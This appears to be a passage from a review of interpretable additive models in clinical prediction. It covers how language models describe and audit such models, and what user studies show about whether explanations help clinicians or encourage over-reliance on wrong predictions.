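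### A curve that rises and falls

One surgeon asked whether the relation between age and satisfaction was really a curve. Berman and colleagues were pleased with the question because it showed that the surgeon understood what the model assumed. With a GAM, the relation could well be a curve, and the proof would then no longer cover every case.

The natural extension replaces b(x − x̄) with f(x) − f(x̄), the height of the curve at the patient's value minus its height at the average value. The inference about the patient is still correct, because "relatively high" still means at or above average. The inference about direction is also correct if the curve only rises or only falls, but it fails if the curve does both. In an invented example, the average temperature is 36.8°C and the risk of death is lowest at 37.2°C.

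| Patient's temperature | f(x) − f(x̄) | Phrase | Rule a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.0°C | +0.8 | Relatively low temperature raises the risk | The lower the temperature, the higher the risk |
| 37.2°C | −0.1 | Relatively high temperature lowers the risk | The higher the temperature, the lower the risk |
| 40.0°C | +1.2 | Relatively high temperature raises the risk | The higher the temperature, the higher the risk |

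Each phrase is true for its patient, but none of the three rules holds for the whole curve. A doctor who saw the last two patients on the same morning might also think the program was broken. Interactions can cause a similar failure.

A developer can avoid the problem by allowing only curves that never change direction. Another remedy, which Berman and colleagues suggest when medicine clearly defines a healthy value, is to compare patients with that value instead of the average. The rule "the further from normal, the higher the risk" would then be true for temperature, but not for creatinine in the intensive care data, where the risk peaks and then falls.

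### Language models that describe curves

A large language model can describe any shape, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of phrases. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted the curves of an EBM to text and gave them to GPT-4. The conversion loses nothing, because each curve is a list of intervals and values. The pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so GPT-4 described one curve at a time, pointed out anything surprising, and then combined its summaries into an account of the whole model.

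GPT-4 flagged that risk fell at creatinine levels above 5, and suggested that the sickest patients might have received more aggressive care. It also flagged negative albumin values, which are impossible. Its training data may have included descriptions of some of these patterns, since researchers had published papers on the pneumonia data, though not the data themselves. GPT-4 also labeled some expected patterns as surprising, such as risk falling as systolic blood pressure rose, even though very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients.

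One of its answers was badly wrong. When the researchers asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 found the right interval, read age's contribution of 0.29 and converted that number alone to a probability of 57.2%. Their paper calls this correct, but GPT-4 had left out the intercept. About 10.9% of the patients in the pneumonia data died, and adding 0.29 to the log-odds of that rate gives a risk of roughly 14%. GPT-4 made the same mistake when it estimated that five more years of age add 3.4 percentage points of risk, when the effect is probably less than one point. The researchers specialise in these models and missed the error, so a doctor could easily miss it too.

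Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how accurately language models read the curves.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a curve's height at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described nine of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling. Bordt and colleagues consider these honest mistakes because most of the nine curves nearly fit the description, but such a description could leave out a dip like the one for creatinine.

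They also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or repeating what it had learned in training. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. It also correctly described the changes in a model of iris flowers. The researchers acknowledge that such examples are far from conclusive. GPT-3.5 had failed a simpler test in 2023, when Lengerich and colleagues asked it about surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it the model. It invented five surprises, including a lower death rate among smokers.

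### Checking the text

These two models are now old, but explanations from their successors also need checking. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each input's rank, sign and value from a written explanation. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. This would catch a reversed sign but not an error like the 57.2%, where GPT-4 had the right input, sign and value but misunderstood the scale. Developers can prevent that error by calculating the risk with ordinary code and using the language model only for the wording.

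*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a minimal faithfulness check on written explanations of credit risk. The system that wrote them followed the design the literature recommends, but it failed the check. The paper also cites studies in which readers preferred written explanations to tables of numbers, and concludes that a wrong written explanation is therefore worse than a wrong table.

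Another approach is to change the model so that a language model can read it more easily. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly revises types of model to improve both their accuracy and an interpretability score. The score depends on how well a language model answers quantitative questions about a trained model from its printed description alone. A high score is no evidence that a doctor could answer the same questions.

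The most thorough recent test is Liu and Yang's (2026) *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models, including two EBMs, on records from a large stroke trial. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, choosing inputs and seeing only the predicted log-odds. A program judged its answers by rules the researchers had fixed in advance.

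GPT-6 Astra described each model with a formula. For the EBMs and their copies, the formulas accounted for 99% of the variation in the models' log-odds, with an average error of 0.085. But the typical formula across all the models had 128 terms, and Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read it at a glance. A hospital with its own EBM doesn't need an approximation, because it can give the language model the exact curves. The method is more useful when a company sells access to predictions and keeps the model secret.

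GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and a program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. In an earlier study by Liu and Yang, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models with a calculator also performed about as well as well-designed programs. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find other kinds.

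GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, an average of 22.5 per audit for the EBMs, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. Most were steps in the curves, which every EBM has. Of the reported problems that the program could check, it could not find 15% in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra almost always listed it first. But of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws, 21 still listed problems, and in 11 of those the program could not find the first problem listed. A doctor who read only the first problem listed for such a model would therefore often worry needlessly.

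A language model can describe an additive model well without giving a doctor much new information about patients. In the models without planted flaws, the audits also produced 601 relationships that GPT-6 Astra flagged as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Bars and pictures in perinatal care

Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, used an EBM to predict psychological distress among Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia. Because they had usable records from only 288 mothers, they used generative AI to produce artificial patient records, which they added to the training data. They did not use a language model to write the explanations.

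The mothers had answered questions on a tablet by choosing pictures that matched their lives. The prototype dashboard reuses these pictures and shows a mother's most important answers as coloured bars. For one mother, hardly ever blaming herself lowered the estimated risk, while needing help with housing raised it. The researchers want a midwife to go through the bars with the mother and ask whether they match her experience. They warn that a factor's contribution to the estimated risk does not show that it is a cause.

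The researchers tested the predictions only on real mothers' records. Adding as many artificial records as real ones raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7%, but the AUC hardly changed (0.933 and 0.934). These scores may be too high because the team chose the model's 20 inputs before setting aside the test records.

They also checked whether the explanations were stable. The ranking of inputs by importance was similar with and without the artificial records, with a correlation of 0.82. When they randomly changed a few answers, the pattern of contributions stayed much the same. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a midwife or mother would understand the bars, and the team has yet to test the dashboard with users. The bars are also exact only as a description of the model, and half of the records used to train it were artificial.

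### Choosing a model to suit the reader

Zhong and colleagues showed that many GAMs can fit the same data almost equally well, so a developer can also choose the one whose curves suit a particular reader. That reader still sees the exact curves of the model that makes the predictions, not an approximation.

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested matching models to individual people. They asked 108 people with management experience to imagine running a bicycle rental company. They trained 92 EBMs of similar accuracy that differed in which inputs they left out, how many heat maps they had, how finely they divided the inputs, and which curves could not change direction. 53 participants rated how helpful various models were, and a program used each person's ratings to choose which model to show next and, at the end, which one matched them best.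 The other 55 also rated models but received one at random. All participants then wrote five insights for managing the company.

The program chose 44 different models for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues see as evidence that readers have distinct needs. The number alone doesn't show this, because picking at random from 92 models would give about 40 different ones. Better evidence is that individuals' ratings were more consistent than chance. However, matching models to people did not improve their insights, which scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with matched models and 1.88 with random ones. The two groups also found their models about equally useful and easy to use.

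Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that five inputs may have been too few for the choice of model to matter, and that most insights only described the plots. Matching might help more with a medical model that has dozens of curves, but two doctors discussing the same patient could then see different curves and slightly different risks. The study's participants worked alone, so they did not face this problem.

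## When an added explanation is needed, and whether it helps

Hegselmann and colleagues wanted experts to validate a GAM once, so that doctors could then use its predictions without an explanation for each patient. The opposing view is that anyone who acts on a prediction, or is affected by the result, needs reasons they can understand. If one validation is enough, only the reviewers need to see the plots. If not, the hospital has to build a bedside display that explains each prediction.

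### The argument for validating once

A GAM's plots show every term exactly, so experts who approve all the plots have also approved every contribution a term could make to a future patient's prediction. Doctors who later use the model therefore don't need those contributions explained.

Doctors using a black box with SHAP charts would have to keep checking the charts for new patients. Each chart covers one patient, and the next patient's prediction may depend on a pattern that nobody has seen yet.

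That approval depends on the experts' judgement, and the twelve doctors in Münster agreed about which functions to keep no more often than chance would predict. A doctor who hears that an expert has approved the model therefore learns little. Reviewers can discuss each function until they agree, as the later Münster team did, but that team expected another team to choose differently. Once reviewers edit the functions, approving each one also doesn't guarantee that their sum is sensible. If they steepen the curves of two overlapping inputs, for example, patients with high values of both get the correction twice. The edited model therefore needs a test of its overall accuracy as well as a review of its plots.

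A more serious problem with validating a model only once is that data change. A change in how the Münster hospital measured blood clotting made some curves outdated, and most of the jumps in the Boston age curve disappeared in later data. The plots of a model in use don't show such changes, because the curves stay as they were when the experts approved them.

A hospital can deal with this by repeating the review, which took about twelve working hours in Münster and could be done every year. It could save time by refitting the model and reviewing only the curves that changed. However, when inputs overlap, refitting can shift an effect from one input to another, so some curves would change for no medical reason. At most, the argument shows that experts can validate a model for a particular hospital, purpose and period.

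### What validation leaves to the doctor at the bedside

Listing each input's contribution to a patient's risk can help a doctor catch data-entry errors that earlier validation of the model could not. Suppose somebody typed a breathing rate of 32 for the invented 78-year-old patient when the true rate was 12, and the curve is at zero for a rate of 12. The screen would show a risk of 18.2% instead of the correct 9.1%, and nothing about that figure would look wrong. But if the screen also lists "respiratory rate 32: +0.8", a doctor who has just watched the patient breathing quietly will probably notice the error.

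Doctors can also use the list of inputs to see what the model leaves out. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient recently had chemotherapy can see that the model doesn't take this into account.

An explanation can improve a decision only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong and the reader can see the difference. A GAM's contributions look different when a value was mistyped or a curve has the wrong sign, such as asthma lowering the risk. But when the model lacks a fact about the patient that the doctor doesn't know either, the contributions look just as reasonable as they would for a correct prediction. Explanations may make readers more confident without making them better at catching mistakes. Studies with people are needed to find out whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

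### Whether people use a model they can see into

Many people hope that showing how a model works will overcome algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's predictions even when they are better than one's own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this with a GAM. They asked 280 people recruited online to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, for a bonus of up to £5. They showed about half of the participants the model's shape plots before the task and told everyone that its average error was 80 bicycles.

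They also varied how much control people had. One group chose between using the model's predictions unchanged and predicting alone. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group made no initial choice, and they saw every model prediction and could change it freely.

| Condition | Chose to use the model | Average error (bicycles) |
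|---|---|---|
| Saw the shape plots | 63.9% | 108.8 |
| Did not see the plots | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Could adjust freely | no choice to make | 100.0 |

Being able to adjust the predictions clearly made people more willing to use the model. The plots made little difference, and their effects on choice and error were not statistically significant, but these results don't rule out an effect. The 95% interval for the difference in choice runs from about 11 percentage points fewer people using the model to 18 points more. People who saw the plots also had smaller errors at all three levels of control, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of this size on error would take about 1,300 to 2,000 participants.

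The experiment is better evidence about showing people plots in advance than about explaining predictions. Participants saw the general curves, not the contributions for each hour they had to predict, and nobody checked whether they had understood or even studied the curves. The contributions were also measured in bicycles, which are much easier to read than log-odds. Doctors are always free to depart from a prediction, so they most resemble the group that could adjust freely. In that group, the average error was 96.6 with the plots and 102.7 without them.

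### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Recent experiments with clinicians have mostly used other kinds of model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, without the measurements they would normally take. Each judged 65 images three times, at least a day apart: unaided, then with a neural network's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the network had classed as similar, to suggest that the fetus looked like others of a certain age.

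| What the clinicians had | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| The image only | 23.5 |
| The model's estimate | 15.7 |
| The estimate and an explanation | 14.3 |

The estimate helped a great deal, but the further average gain with explanations could easily be chance. It might also come from practice, because the explanations were always in the last round. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who said the explanations had helped them had tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as the clinicians' age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

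The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have had a lower average error if they had accepted all its estimates. One clinician agreed with the model on every image and wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was "as much explanation as I need". This view resembles the validate-once argument, but it applies equally to a black box, because the clinician wanted evidence about the predictions, not the curves.

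Explanations can help specialists on average. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, reports that average accuracy rose from 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with the same prediction plus an explanation. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but not everyone benefited: with explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 22 did the same and 20 did worse.

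In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a much more elaborate display. Their program, AICare, uses a neural network to predict premature births and deaths among dialysis patients. It shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, a ranked list of the factors behind it, and a summary by a language model. Thirteen nephrology staff, including nurses and students, and three obstetricians each judged five patients with AICare and five from ordinary records.

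Participants reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare. The evidence on accuracy comes from only eight of them, who made 29 correct judgements out of 40 (72.5%) with the program and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it. Senior staff seemed to do better with the program and junior staff worse, but the junior staff's loss was only two answers out of 15. The paper counts three of the eight as junior, although only one fits its definition of five years' experience or less. Without the program, participants saw ordinary records with no prediction, so any gain could be due to the prediction and not to the explanations.

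These studies are only a weak test of the objection that doctors have no time for explanations. In the ultrasound study, clinicians took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine senior clinicians took 132 seconds per patient with AICare and 114 without, which would add about six minutes to a round of 20 patients. They used more of the interactive features than the three juniors did, apparently to check the program's reasoning. The juniors took 75 seconds with AICare and 111 without. But the AICare sessions took place in a quiet office, with no other patients waiting.

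### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

The largest of these experiments, on skin diseases, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues reported it in 2025 as *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

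The lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
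|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons strengthened the effect of the AI's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. They gave the largest average gain, 7.7 percentage points against 4.8 for the answer alone, but only because the AI was right so often. If the changes in the table stayed the same, written reasons would lose their advantage over the answer alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Explanations that help when a model is new could therefore do harm if changing data made the model much less accurate.

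The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from an image without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the images when they worked alone. The AI's answer raised this by 25.8 percentage points without an explanation and by 17.7 points with written reasons, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong answers from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protects against bad advice.

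Part of this resilience may come from the difficulty of the task. The physicians were right about only one image in nine, so a wrong suggestion could spoil few correct answers, while the lay people started at 69.7% and had many more to lose. A fairer comparison is with the 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so expertise probably gives some protection. Xu's explanation, in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and use the AI's explanation to check it, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

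This protection may depend on whether physicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When they saw the AI's answer and written reasons first, the share who were right only where the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points, more than with any other type of explanation. That measure also counts physicians who would have missed the difficult images anyway, so it overstates how many were following the AI. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

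Two other studies give reason to doubt that doctors are immune. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten doctors in Pavia to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each doctor saw ten patients, with a prediction that was wrong for five of them. The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so they accepted at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones on average. (A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been best.) The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the agreement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with a language model whose answers and citations were sometimes incorrect, and found that the model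 made them more accurate but also led to false reliance.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to this risk. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, found that clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of the 22 assessments of usefulness. In the study by Brown and colleagues, all three types of explanation raised trust in the model, but the study included only patients whom the model had classified as high-risk, so it couldn't show whether participants would also trust the model when it was wrong.

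### What carries over to additive models

Bohlen and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these to use a GAM, and it involved neither doctors nor patients. The image studies are the furthest from medical GAMs, because an image has no named inputs and a heat map or text explanation may not match what the network computed. A GAM's contributions are exact, but the danger that Xu and colleagues found remains if a language model turns those contributions into fluent reasons, because it will justify wrong predictions as fluently as right ones.

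Bergomi and colleagues' study is closer to the case of GAMs, because the predictions came from tables of ordinary clinical data. The doctors saw SHAP charts and if-then rules for a boosted-tree model, as well as a Bayesian network, which links inputs and outcome through probabilities. They preferred the SHAP charts, mainly for their simplicity. A GAM without interactions can produce almost the same chart from its own contributions, with exact values. The Bayesian network was not popular, even though it is interpretable by design, and its ratings differed between specialists in emergency medicine and in infectious diseases. When pairs of doctors rated the same explanations, no pair reached even moderate agreement about any method.

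AICare also has a display that resembles a shape plot. It plots an input's value against its importance and the predicted risk across many patients. Some clinicians liked seeing a patient's value in context, but one obstetrician told Zhu and colleagues that the display was hard to learn and more suitable for engineers validating the model. This fits a division of labour where reviewers study the curves and doctors at the bedside see one patient's contributions. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement directly by giving doctors a GAM's predictions, some of them wrong, with and without the exact contributions.

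### Patients' legal right to an explanation

Patients in the European Union have a narrower right to an explanation than medical papers sometimes suggest. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can interpret its output correctly, and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. These requirements are less specific than the one Bergomi and colleagues describe, which is that every clinical AI system must explain its reasoning to users.

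Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. It does not cover a model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that giving the person a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, but that telling them how different data would have changed the result might. Shape plots on a log-odds scale probably wouldn't meet it for most patients, but a GAM makes it easy to calculate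 how different data would have changed a patient's result.

This right usually doesn't apply when a doctor makes the decision and treats the prediction as one consideration among several. It might apply if the doctor follows the prediction almost automatically, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

### Matching the explanation to the reader and the task

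The studies are too small to support firm rules, but together with the structure of GAMs they suggest different choices for different readers.

| Reader and task | What to provide | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or doctor reviewing the whole model | The shape plots | A few dozen curves at most, histograms of patients' values, time, and a modeller to consult |
| Doctor deciding about one patient | An exact restatement of the patient's values, contributions and risk | The doctor forms an opinion first, and the items shown account for most of the prediction |
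| Either of them, when the model has hundreds of terms or heat maps that nobody can interpret | A simpler model | The simpler model also makes the predictions, and the loss of accuracy is acceptable |
| Patient asking why the risk is high | A clinician's account of the main reasons | The clinician understands the contributions and doesn't present them as causes |
| Anyone asking what a treatment would change | Evidence about the treatment | No explanation of the model can answer this |

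An exact restatement can still mislead if it is incomplete, like the list of six contributions for the readmission patient. A developer can add a seventh bar for all the other terms combined, so the doctor can see how much the list leaves out. If that bar is the longest for most patients, the model is too large to explain by listing contributions, and it is better to simplify it.

Doctors also need the size of each effect in percentage points. A simple method is for the program to replace one input with a typical value, keep the rest, and report the new risk. For the 78-year-old patient, it would report a risk of 18.2%, or 9.1% with a normal breathing rate. The doctor has to remember that this is a change in the model's prediction, and that slowing the patient's breathing with a sedative would not halve the actual risk.

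Explanations are least useful when the model is reliably more accurate than its user and the user has no information beyond the model's inputs. The ultrasound task came close to this, since the clinicians saw the same image the network was given and were less accurate than the network even with explanations. In such a case, explanations mostly give people reasons to depart from a better estimate, and evidence of the model's accuracy on similar patients is more useful. Doctors at the bedside are rarely in that position, because they can examine the patient. A list of contributions is worth their time mainly when it lets them check whether the model included what they have seen.
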